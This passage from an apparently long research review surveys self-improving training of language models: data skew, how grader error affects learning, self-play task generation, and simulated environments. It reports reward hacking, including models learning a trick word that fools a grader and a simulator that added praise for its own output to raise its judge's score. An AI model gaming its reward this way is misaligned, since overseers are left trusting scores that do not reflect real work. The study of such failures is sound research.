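*Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (Guo, Xi and colleagues, 2025) tracked the skew over five rounds of training on mathematics problems with images. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty, but in the self-generated data the easiest level made up 51.1% of the examples and the hardest was nearly absent. With each round, problems the model always solved took up more of the data, and those it solved a quarter of the time took up less. Its answers to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter.

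There are several ways to rebalance the data, and the example with two task types shows their drawbacks. Keeping only four examples of the easier type throws away 36 good ones. Using each harder example ten times adds no information and may lead the model to memorize it. Collecting 40 different successes on the harder type would take about 900 more attempts. Starting new attempts partway through a successful solution takes less computation, but it requires a success to start from.

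Guo and colleagues tested versions of all four. With eight attempts per problem, one model's average accuracy on three tests rose from 31.2% to 41.0% with ordinary self-training, and to between 41.8% and 42.8% with rebalancing, where repeating examples did best. The skew therefore reduced the gain in this experiment but left most of it.

### When wrong scores reverse learning

A grader can make two kinds of mistake: it can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. Let r be the share of right answers that it accepts and w the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Youden's index, a statistic from 1950, is the difference:

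J = r − w

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of J determines whether GRPO makes a model better or worse at a fixed task, provided the errors are random. The main step takes only a little algebra. If a model answers correctly with probability a, its average score is ar + (1 − a)w. Subtracting this from the average score of right answers, and then from that of wrong answers, gives

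right answers: r − ar − (1 − a)w = (1 − a)J  
wrong answers: w − ar − (1 − a)w = −aJ

GRPO makes answers that score above average more likely, so right answers become more common if J is positive and wrong answers become more common if it is negative. The table applies this to 100 attempts by a model that is right 20% of the time.

| | J = 0.6 | J = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90%, or 18 of 20 | 40%, or 8 of 20 |
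| Wrong answers accepted | 30%, or 24 of 80 | 60%, or 48 of 80 |
| Average score | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Right answers, relative to average | +0.48 | −0.16 |
| Wrong answers, relative to average | −0.12 | +0.04 |

The model improves with the better grader even though more than half of the answers that grader accepts are wrong. The worse grader gives a higher average score while training the model to answer incorrectly, so a rising score does not prove that the model is learning.

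Rad and colleagues also derive the speed of the change. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, it is

da/dt = η × (J/σ) × a²(1 − a)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The model in the table would learn about half as fast with the better grader as with a perfect one. As long as J stays positive, its accuracy still approaches 100%.

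The formula therefore predicts that random errors delay learning but don't change the final result. Rad and colleagues' experiment on Python problems supports the prediction about the sign of J. However, the models trained with noisy graders had not caught up with the model trained with a perfect grader when training stopped, so the prediction about the final result is unresolved.

### Errors that a model can learn to cause

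Random errors average out because they don't depend on what the model writes. A wrong answer that passes once will usually fail when the model gives it again. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these with systematic errors, which depend on the question and the answer. For example, if a grader accepts any answer containing a certain word, the model can learn to use that word, so the error rate changes during training.

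This can turn a good grader into a bad one. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right, and the grader accepts 90% of those. Another 2% are wrong but use a trick that always fools the grader. The grader rejects the remaining 78%, which are also wrong. At first it accepts 2 of every 80 wrong answers, so J is 0.875, which looks excellent. Training reduces the share of answers the grader rejects. Once only right answers and the trick are left, the grader accepts 90% of the right answers and 100% of the wrong ones. J is then −0.1, and further training favours the trick over right answers.

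Measuring J before training therefore gives little protection against reward hacking. The outcome depends on how the trick affects the model's reasoning. If the trick is harmless, such as an opening word, the model can still reason correctly, but every answer soon passes, so all scores are equal and learning stops. If the trick replaces reasoning, accuracy can collapse. Egashira and colleagues produced both outcomes by changing only the word.

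A grader that systematically rejects right answers is usually less dangerous, because the model can learn to avoid whatever triggers the rejections. If the grader rejects answers in one format, the model mostly learns to use another. But if it rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn anything from its grades in that subject.

An average over many tasks can also hide the problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a set of software tests had a positive J overall, yet nearly half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs. Systems that write their own tasks can even create the conditions for error themselves. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) found in *Survive or Collapse* that when a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers, faulty tasks can earn more reward than sound ones.

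### What the remedies cost

One remedy for a flawed simulator is to train in many different ones. Domain randomization, which is common in robotics, randomly varies properties such as friction so that the policy cannot rely on one simulator's mistakes. Chen and Hu (2021) prove in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* that, under mild conditions, a policy trained this way can work in the real world without any real training samples. Their theory also shows that memory is important. A robot that remembers its first few steps can work out how slippery the floor is and adjust, while one without memory has to use the same compromise on every floor.

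More variety makes the training problem harder. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a worst-case bound on the sim-to-real gap that grows as N³ log N for N candidate simulators, so doubling their number raises the bound more than eightfold. Random sampling also rarely produces a realistic simulator when many properties vary. If ten properties each have to fall within the right tenth of their range, only one random simulator in ten billion is close to reality. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) concludes that developers need strong prior knowledge to choose the ranges. Real data can narrow them, but developers have to collect it. Variety also doesn't help if all the simulators share a fault. A thousand copies of the expenses system with different layouts will not teach a model to attach receipts if every copy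 accepts forms without them.

Another remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the data barely cover. Suppose a familiar action has an average score of 0.6 in 10,000 records and an unfamiliar one has 0.8 in four. Subtracting a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of records, changes these estimates to 0.59 and 0.30, so the system chooses the familiar action. This protects it from a lucky or faulty estimate, but also keeps it close to what its data already show, even if the unfamiliar action is better. A related method plans for the worst case within a set of possible environments, but Dann and colleagues note that developers often don't know what that set should contain.

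If the system can collect new real data, the opposite approach can work better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes algorithms that deliberately explore uncertain situations. If the system is too optimistic about one of them, trying it produces data that corrects the mistake. Without a real environment, the same optimism would lead the system to the simulator's errors.

Of these remedies, only fresh real samples add information about reality, but they are often the hardest to collect. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists the reasons: robots wear out and can damage things, an agent on a live website may delete or send something by mistake, and developers can't copy the real world thousands of times to run attempts in parallel.

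A small amount of real data may also not be enough. Turgeman and Tirer's guarantee for any fixed share of real data assumes that the training pool keeps its earlier batches. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied generative models of the kind used for images, training them each round only on new real data and the latest model's output. With 10% real data, the generated samples drifted further from the true distribution each round, while with 90% they remained stable.

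Choosing samples well can reduce the number needed. Dann and colleagues train a second policy to find where a policy's value differs most between the simulator and reality, and collect real data there. In their control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

The equivalent for a flawed grader is to occasionally use an accurate but expensive one. Egashira and colleagues found that accurate grading at one training step in ten was mostly enough to restore progress when a systematic error had only stopped learning. When the error caused collapse, accurate grading at one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took accurate grading at every second step. The models usually kept the trick but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

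An easier safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Rad and colleagues show that this prevents accuracy from falling to zero when the grader has negative J. But it also prevents accuracy from reaching 100% when the grader is good, and it cannot make a misleading grader informative.

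## Experiments with models that write their own training tasks

In theory, a self-improving system can fail through its tasks, its environment or its scores. Language models that write their own training tasks are a good way to find out which of these matters most in practice, because researchers can remove one outside input at a time. Since 2025 several groups have done so, mostly on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Self-written tasks improved these models considerably at first, but how long the improvement lasted depended on which outside inputs the researchers kept.

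### What "zero data" leaves in place

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues trained one language model both to write small programming puzzles and to solve them. A puzzle consists of a Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The model then has to work out one of the three parts from the other two.

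Suppose the program reverses a list and adds the first two items, and the input is [4, 1, 7]. In one type of puzzle, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output, which is 8. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces 8. Python accepts any input that works. In the third, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests that program on examples the solver has not seen.

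Python also checks each proposal. A program must run without errors, avoid certain unsafe packages and give the same output twice. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's pass rate p:

reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right one time in eight, and no reward for an impossible puzzle. It therefore receives the most reward for puzzles that are hard but still solvable.

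Zhao and colleagues got their best 7-billion-parameter result with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, an Alibaba model specialised in code. Its average score on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, reached 48.6%.

"Zero data" refers only to the training tasks. Zhao and colleagues supplied a single puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. But the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and Python provided every correct output. Larger starting models also improved more, with coder models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

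Part of the gain probably came from skills that the pretrained model had but did not yet use well. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general 7-billion-parameter model, which had ordinary training in answering questions, scored 46.7% on the same tests. The model trained by self-play scored only 3.7 points higher, compared with its ten-point gain over an untuned model.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed Python as well. They made two copies of one pretrained model and trained one as the proposer and the other as the solver. The loop has no source of correct answers, so it uses a vote. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, the solver answers each question several times and the most common answer becomes the label. If a is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

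1 − 2|a − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The solver then trains on questions with a close to one half and earns a point for each answer that matches the label. On Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, R-Zero raised mathematics scores by 6.49 points and general reasoning scores by 7.54.

A model can learn without being given correct answers if its attempts at each question are scored by voting. In a simple version, an answer's score is the share of attempts that gave the same answer. If 60% of the attempts are right and the other 40% all give the same wrong answer, right answers score 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4. The average score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so right answers score above average and training makes them more common. If the shares are reversed, the wrong answer becomes more common instead.

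Training therefore pushes the model's answers to each question towards the one that was most common at the start. Suppose a model is right in 55% of its attempts, but its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions. This difference is another example of the generation-verification gap, with voting as the check. Training on the voted answers can raise the model's accuracy to about 70%, but no further unless practice on one question helps with others.

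So the method depends on whether the answers the model is most likely to give tend to be right. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, Bingxiang He and colleagues (2026) study rewards that a model derives from its own outputs. According to Pu and colleagues, He's team argues that such rewards work when the model's initial confidence matches correctness and fail when it does not.

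R-Zero makes this condition harder to meet as training goes on, because its proposer is rewarded most when only half of the solver's answers agree. An answer with a bare majority is usually less likely to be correct than one that is nearly unanimous. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of correct labels in R-Zero fell from 79% to 63% and that its performance got worse after three or four rounds. Huang and colleagues give some of their main results after three rounds, just before that decline would show.

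### Deciding which tasks to train on

Absolute Zero uses Python both to reject faulty tasks and to provide the correct answers. Pu and colleagues separated these two functions in an experiment where Qwen3-4B-Base wrote short Python programs and predicted the programs' output. With the filter for faulty tasks on, a task entered the training pool only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any proposal in a readable format was added.

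Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. They scored the solver either against the true output or by how much its 16 answers agreed with each other. The proposer received a higher reward for harder tasks, with difficulty measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. They ran seven of the eight possible combinations in both Python and a very small artificial language.

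| Filter | Solver scored by | Difficulty measured by | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | True output | Proposer's claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
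| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the model learned with the filter and collapsed without it, whichever reward was used. With the filter on, rewarding true outputs gave an accuracy only 0.04 higher than rewarding agreement. A reward for agreement contains no information about what Python prints, so the pretrained model probably already had most of this ability. Training brought it out, perhaps partly by teaching the model to answer in the expected form. Even the runs without true outputs were not closed loops, since Python still rejected faulty programs.

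With the filter off, the agreement reward led the solver to give unanimous wrong answers. Within about 200 training steps, the difference between its reward and its true accuracy was close to 1, the largest possible value. Once all 16 answers agree, every advantage is zero, so training no longer corrects the mistake.

Scoring by the true output failed in Python because the proposer began to write programs without a fixed output. For example, a program that prints a set of words may list them in a different order each time it runs. No solver can predict that order, so the solver's score depends on luck. This explains why the model stopped learning, but it does not fully explain why accuracy fell almost to zero, since purely random scores should have left it near 0.14.

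Experiments in the small language test this explanation. The language has 15 operations and two whole-number variables, and every valid expression has exactly one whole number as its result, so unpredictable outputs are impossible. Without the filter, runs scored by agreement still lost accuracy, but runs scored by the true output stayed near their starting level. Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is sufficient without a filter is therefore true of Python but not of every environment, because correct scores can prevent collapse when the environment rules out ambiguous tasks.

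The small-language test had 150 problems per run, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The two collapses are much larger than that, but the improvements with the filter on are only about two standard errors, so they are weaker evidence of learning than the Python results.

Pu and colleagues also report what they call a paradox, in which a solver trained on agreement without a filter collapsed faster when the training software used true outputs to measure difficulty. They suggest that the proposer then writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner. The evidence is thin because it consists of a difference in speed between two Python runs that both ended near zero. In the small language, the same change left the solver with higher accuracy, 0.38 compared with 0.18.

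### How strict the filter has to be

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues tested how many mistakes a loop can tolerate by letting failing programs through with a fixed probability, which they call the leak. These runs scored the solver by agreement and measured difficulty by the proposer's own claims.

Accuracy at predicting program outputs fell only slightly at first, from 0.674 with no leak to 0.668 at a 5% leak and 0.651 at 20%, but dropped to 0.004 at 40%. The problem was visible much earlier in the training data, where the difference between the solver's reward and its true accuracy had already risen from 0.16 to 0.44 at a 5% leak.

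At a 40% leak, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average score over several kinds of test was 0.329, slightly above the starting value of 0.313. The share of bad tasks in the pool differs from the leak because it depends on how many failing programs the proposer writes, and Pu and colleagues argue that bad tasks in the pool lead it to write more of them. This feedback would explain why the loop collapsed while the filter's Youden index was still 0.6, although the theory behind that index concerns errors in scoring answers to fixed tasks.

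One further run is a reason for caution about the exact thresholds. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict filter for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy was 0.420 at step 450 and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.674 and 0.686 under the strict filter. A 5% leak from the beginning had done almost no harm, so either a late change is especially damaging or results vary considerably from run to run. Pu and colleagues do not report repeated runs, which would distinguish the two explanations.

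Even with a strict filter, the loop eventually stops improving. In the run with true outputs throughout, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new tasks. It then learned more slowly by reusing old tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Late in training with a strict filter, only about 0.7% of proposals entered the pool, or roughly one of the 128 proposed at each step.

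Loosening the filter did not help, because faulty programs were not the main cause of the shortage. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the proposer producing few new tasks at the right difficulty for the solver. They suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

### Training on after the tasks stop being new

Wang and colleagues studied what happens when a loop continues after its supply of new material runs out. To measure novelty, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters on the questions and answers from one round. They then compare its average prediction error, per word or word fragment, on the next round's text with its error on the text it trained on:

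gain in round t = error on round t − error on round t − 1

A positive gain means that the new round contains patterns the previous one lacked. Wang and colleagues call this the learnable information gain and prove that, if the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. But the gain measures how unfamiliar the text is, regardless of whether it is true, so a round of nonsense would have a high gain.

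In Wang and colleagues' main 15-round run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain reached zero at round 3. Accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Wang and colleagues date the start of the decline to round 9, but accuracy had already fallen to 38.3% by round 8.

The paper calls this run R-Zero in one place and "vanilla" in others. Its implementation notes describe a bare loop that compares answers with correct ones and does not select its questions, so the run differs in important ways from Huang and colleagues' R-Zero method. A separate run of the full R-Zero method lasted longer, peaking at 48.7% in round 9 and ending at 44.3%.

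Solutions also became less varied in the bare loop. Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.64 to 1.41. The model was becoming less likely to answer correctly on one attempt, and it was also losing solutions it could find earlier.

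Scores for all six methods tested rose and then declined. Absolute Zero peaked at 48.3% and ended at 41.6%, even though it checks tasks and answers with Python. The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B was trained on mathematics and Qwen3-4B on programming problems.

In every case the gain fell below a tenth of its first-round value before accuracy peaked, so the drop is a useful warning. Stopping once the gain had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3% across the six methods, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on held-out questions no longer improved did slightly better, at 47.0%, but that requires questions with known answers.

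The order of events does not prove that a lack of novelty caused the decline, but the effect of adding new material is better evidence. After the gain had run out, Wang and colleagues continued training on questions from public mathematics collections, choosing unfamiliar ones that resembled the model's past failures. This raised the average mathematics score by another 2.1 points, to 55.7%. They took only the questions from the collections, and the model still wrote and checked its own solutions. A shortage of tasks had therefore been limiting the loop, since new questions raised the score without any correct answers being supplied.

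### Drawing questions from documents

SPICE continually gives the proposer new material from 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in it. The solver must answer without seeing the passage. One model plays both roles, as in Absolute Zero.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the sizes of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the proposer generated a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. Later it generated one about an imaginary planet whose moon exactly covers its star during eclipses. The question gave the sizes of the moon and star and the distance to the moon, and the solver had to work out the distance to the star. The answer was still a figure from the passage, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but finding it now required reasoning about proportions.

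On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE raised the average score on 11 tests from 35.8% to 44.9%. Liu and colleagues also ran two competing methods with the same setup and got 39.5% for R-Zero and 40.7% for Absolute Zero. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter proposer that had no documents, the average was 43.0%, lower than with SPICE's much smaller proposer, which had documents and trained along with the solver.

Removing the documents and leaving the rest of the method unchanged lowered final accuracy from 43.9% to 40.7% in the same experiment. The documents therefore accounted for about 3 of the 8 points gained.

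The choice of documents also determined what the model got better at:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Mathematics only | 53.4% | 29.8% |
| General subjects only | 44.4% | 37.0% |
| Both | 50.6% | 35.0% |

Mathematics documents raised mathematics scores by 13 points but general reasoning scores by only 2. General documents raised general reasoning scores by 9 points and mathematics scores by 4. Grounding in documents therefore has its own coverage problem, because the model improves mainly in the subjects the documents cover.

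The choice of reward for the proposer affected accuracy about as much as the documents did. SPICE gives the proposer the highest reward when the solver succeeds half of the time. At a 10% pass rate, SPICE's reward is about 0.28, whereas Absolute Zero's formula would give 0.9. With documents, accuracy was 40.7% using Absolute Zero's formula and 44.9% using SPICE's. A question that the solver almost always gets wrong may be hard, but it may also be badly worded or come with a wrong answer. A reward that peaks at a 50% pass rate gives the proposer less incentive to write such questions.

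Other methods use different outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, a 2025 paper that extends R-Zero, shows the proposer a few human examples and mixes human questions with generated ones. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to search for information. It uses no human-written questions or answers, but its proposer and solver both depend on an external search environment.

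### Adding one fact at a time

Zenil and colleagues tested the effect of outside information in a much simpler setting, without a language model. They chose 48 hidden rules from a collection of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones. The system saw the first eight digits of a sequence, chose a rule that fitted them and then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

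In the closed loop, the system's chosen rule supplied the next digit. After 14 rounds, the system predicted the following 64 digits with an accuracy of 0.538, little better than guessing, and had found only one of the 48 rules. When it received one true digit from a random position each round, accuracy reached 0.990 and it found 42 rules. When it selected the digit on which its best candidate rules differed most, it found all 48 after an average of about 5 rounds.

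The design almost guarantees that the closed loop will fail, because singling out one of 11,250 rules takes about 13.5 bits, and the system started with eight digits and learned nothing more. The experiment does show why a system cannot detect this failure from the inside. In all three versions, the chosen rule fit all the evidence the system had accepted. The experiment also shows the value of choosing which facts to ask for, since random digits took about 7 rounds on average.

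### Competing explanations of collapse

Pu and colleagues attribute collapse to admitting bad tasks, Wang and colleagues to the loss of new information, and Bingxiang He and colleagues to misplaced confidence. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute it to reward hacking by the proposer, which learns to write problems that earn a reward without being useful. According to Pu and colleagues, Bailey, Wen and colleagues address this by adding a third role, a guide that scores each problem for relevance.

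Misplaced confidence cannot explain every case. Wang and colleagues' bare loop declined even though it used correct answers for scoring, and Pu and colleagues' Python runs collapsed without the filter even when scored against the true output. Scoring by agreement doesn't always cause collapse either, because the runs that combined it with a strict filter remained stable.

Bad tasks explain the sudden failures in Pu and colleagues' experiments well, since turning on the filter prevented those failures. They explain the slow decline in Wang and colleagues' runs less convincingly, because Absolute Zero also declined in those runs even though it rejects programs that fail or give varying outputs.

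The loss of new information explains why improvement stops, but not why accuracy then falls. Pu and colleagues' strictly filtered runs had almost no new tasks left, yet their accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Their training recipe may explain the difference from Wang and colleagues' bare loop. Pu and colleagues mixed tasks from earlier in the run into each batch and used a learning rate, which controls the size of each update, that was a tenth as large. They also tested the model on predicting program outputs, whereas Wang and colleagues tested theirs on mathematics.

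These explanations therefore seem to describe different stages of failure. A collapse within a few hundred steps suggests bad tasks are entering the loop. A plateau suggests the loop has run out of useful new tasks, and a slow decline afterwards suggests training has continued too long on familiar material. None of these experiments varied the filter, the supply of new tasks and the scoring all within one loop, so it is still uncertain how much each contributes.

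### Small models and frontier systems

Most of these experiments began with pretrained models that had little or no training in answering questions, so large improvements were easy to get. The leading AI companies' models already have those improvements, so a rise from 0.14 to 0.71 in a small model gives little indication of how much training on self-written tasks would improve them.

The effect of model size is also unclear. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, larger coder models gained more. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base gained 5.7 points while the 4-billion-parameter version gained 9.1, but in another model family the larger model gained slightly more. As models get stronger, the proposer can write more varied tasks, but more of them will be too easy for the solver. Experiments on small models cannot show which effect will be larger in frontier models.

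Short runs can make a method look better than it is, as the decline after R-Zero's early rounds shows, but long runs can make it look worse. Wang and colleagues let their loops continue for up to 11 rounds after accuracy had peaked, whereas a company that saw its model getting worse could stop, return to an earlier version or add new tasks. Their results show what happens to an unattended loop, and a well-managed one might do better.

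The tasks were also short, and a program could compare their answers quickly. A bug in a large repository may take hours to fix, and several repairs may pass the same tests. For such a bug, running a program twice would catch an unstable test but not a misleading description of the bug.

However, at least one of the problems does not depend on model size, because a larger model is no better at predicting a truly random output.

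## Experiments that change the environment or the grader

Researchers can also keep the model the same and change the environment or the grader. Their experiments suggest that training can still work when the environment is only roughly realistic or the grader makes random mistakes. Training works less well when the grader makes the same mistakes on the same tasks every time, and it can fail completely when the model learns to cause the mistakes.

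### Environments that a model writes itself

In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write whole environments instead of single problems. Their method, EvoEnv, uses one model as both proposer and solver, as Absolute Zero does. The proposer writes a Python program that generates a random problem, computes the answer, writes the problem as a question and scores the solver's response. In a sorting environment, for example, the program generates a list of numbers, sorts it with Python's own sorting function and compares the result with the solver's list. One program can supply any number of new problems. Its code is fixed once it enters the training pool, so later changes to the model cannot affect the scoring.

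The method relies on problems for which writing a checker is easier than finding the answer. Some of these problems need a long but routine calculation. For example, a model can write a few lines of code that find the shortest route through a network, and Python will run them without error. The same model may well make a mistake when it has to work through a large network in words.

Other problems are hard to solve but easy to check. One example is finding numbers among 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 that add up to 21. The program can create this problem without searching for a solution by choosing 8 and 13, adding them to get the target, and then mixing in the other three numbers. It checks an answer by adding the selected numbers, and it must accept any selection that reaches the target, including 3, 8 and 10. With 40 numbers there are about a trillion possible selections, but checking one still takes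 a single sum. Both kinds of problem create a lasting generation-verification gap, because the program can generate larger problems as the solver improves.

Shi and colleagues started with ten programs covering such subjects as sorting, networks and number games. The proposer sees examples from this collection and writes new programs, which must pass five layers of automatic checks:

1. The code is valid Python and has all the required parts.
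2. It runs at several difficulty settings and with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.
3. The same seed always gives the same problem and answer.
4. Different seeds and settings give different problems and answers.
5. The scorer accepts the stored answer and rejects altered or malformed ones, and the code that reads the solver's response does not leak the stored answer.

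A program can pass all five and still not compute what its question describes. The model therefore reviews each program three times, and a single rejection keeps the program out of the pool. The verdict does not affect the proposer's reward, so training does not push the proposer toward programs that merely get past the reviewer.

To test this review, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a much stronger OpenAI model, look for bugs in 79 programs that had passed the automatic checks. It found bugs in 35. One review by the small model caught 12 of these, while the three-review rule caught about 30 and wrongly rejected about five sound programs. Roughly one in eleven of the programs that passed the three-review rule was still faulty, by GPT-5.4's assessment.

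The new program then goes through a difficulty check, which it passes if the solver attempts eight of its problems and gets at least one right and at least one wrong. The proposer's reward is highest at a pass rate of 30%, compared with 50% in SPICE, because problems that the solver already solves half the time soon become too easy for it. A novelty check then compares both the wording and the code with those of earlier programs, so it can catch an old program with a new story as well as an old problem with rewritten code. After five rounds of use, a program leaves the pool and can serve as an example for the proposer.

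In 100 training steps, one run added 840 programs to the pool. They fell into at least 45 types, but 68% involved number theory, so the pool was still skewed toward subjects that are easy to check in Python.

### Fixed and changing environments

Shi and colleagues used eight tests of mathematics, science and programming to compare EvoEnv with three other ways of training. The fixed problems came from a public collection of about 17,000 mathematics questions, and the fixed environments were programs written by people.

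| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Nemotron-Cascade-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 72.4% | 71.0% |
| R-Zero | 47.8% | 71.8% | 69.0% |
| Fixed mathematics problems | 45.8% | 64.8% | 63.8% |
| Fixed hand-written environments | 50.3% | 69.2% | 69.5% |
| EvoEnv | 53.1% | 74.8% | 73.2% |

All three models had already been trained extensively to answer questions, and two of them to reason at length. The results are therefore better evidence about well-trained models than most experiments with self-written tasks provide. The gains for these models were also smaller, at 2 to 4 points.

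The harm from the fixed mathematics problems is more certain than the benefit from EvoEnv. Three of the eight tests were run only once per model. On the other five, where scores are averages of 16 runs, the fixed problems lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score by 11 points and EvoEnv raised it by 1.5.

Shi and colleagues argue that a fixed collection soon contains too many problems that the model always or never solves. This explanation fits a plateau better than a decline, as does the explanation that self-play loops run out of new tasks. The collections also differ in subject matter, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of keeping tasks fixed.

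As EvoEnv's problems became harder during training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61, but its accuracy on 50 unfamiliar hand-written environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. When the model trained on fixed environments, its training score barely changed and its accuracy stayed near 72%.

Difficulty and variety both contributed to the gain. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, removing the proposer's reward for valid programs of suitable difficulty cut the average gain from 2.4 points to 0.5. Removing the reward for novelty cut it to 0.6.

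### Environments simulated by a language model

EvoEnv works only where a short program can generate and score the problems. A short program can't reproduce a search engine or a company's internal software, but a language model can imitate them. The model receives the session so far and the agent's latest action, then writes what the environment would have returned. According to Li and colleagues, environments made of code are more reliable, but those made of neural networks are easier to extend.

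*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a simulator, trained at Alibaba for seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines, websites and Android phones. The training data included more than 10 million recorded sessions in real environments. The simulator first learned to predict the environments' responses, along with professional texts on subjects such as law and medicine. It then learned to reason before predicting, from about 7,000 worked examples. In the last stage, which used reinforcement learning, a judge model scored its predictions for qualities such as factual accuracy and consistency, and a program checked whether some of the predictions were correct.

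The simulator itself learned to hack its reward by adding praise for its own output, such as a statement that an operation had filled in every field correctly, which raised the judge's score. Zuo and colleagues countered this by using the program's checks and requiring an exact match where a response had only one correct form.

Even after this training, the simulator was far from exact. The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 when a judge compared its predictions with real responses, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 58.3. For search engines it scored only 37.8.

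The simulator was nevertheless good enough to train agents. Zuo and colleagues expanded a small number of real sessions from OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal AI agents, into 4,000 simulated environments. Training there raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 4.3 points on the benchmark Claw-Eval (from 65.4 to 69.7) and by 7.1 points on QwenClawBench (from 47.9 to 55.0). When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environment instead, the score rose by 1.3 points on Claw-Eval and fell by 0.1 on QwenClawBench. That model had scored 50.8 for accuracy as a simulator. A moderate difference in accuracy may therefore determine whether simulated training helps, although the two simulators could also have differed in how difficult they made the tasks.

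A simulator also needs to know the state of the environment at the start. If nobody has specified which files exist, it has to invent them, and its inventions may make the task impossible. Zuo and colleagues conclude that training gains shrink without a sufficiently detailed starting state. Their evidence comes from two tests in which agents use several software tools:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
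|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without control instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with control instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The control instructions specified what final state counted as success, which errors to introduce, and which results to withhold. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of better information from that of deliberate obstacles. The 0.9-point loss on Tool Decathlon is small enough to be chance, so the middle row is better described as showing no reliable gain than as showing harm.

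Deliberate obstacles mattered in an experiment on web search. Zuo and colleagues built 1,000 fictional worlds with invented facts, such as a smartphone market ranking for 2029, so that the agent could not answer from memory. They trained one agent on a simulated search engine for these worlds and another on a live search engine. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent trained in simulation reached 50.3% on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, while the agent trained on the live search engine reached 45.6%.

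The simulated engine produced the better agent partly because its results were less helpful than a real engine's. It was instructed to hint at answers in the search results without giving them in full, so the agent had to open the pages. That agent went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the agent with the live engine dropped to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information. A developer might get a similar effect by shortening a live engine's results. The experiment is therefore better evidence for designing an environment around a skill than for simulation itself.

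### From simulated to real tools and users

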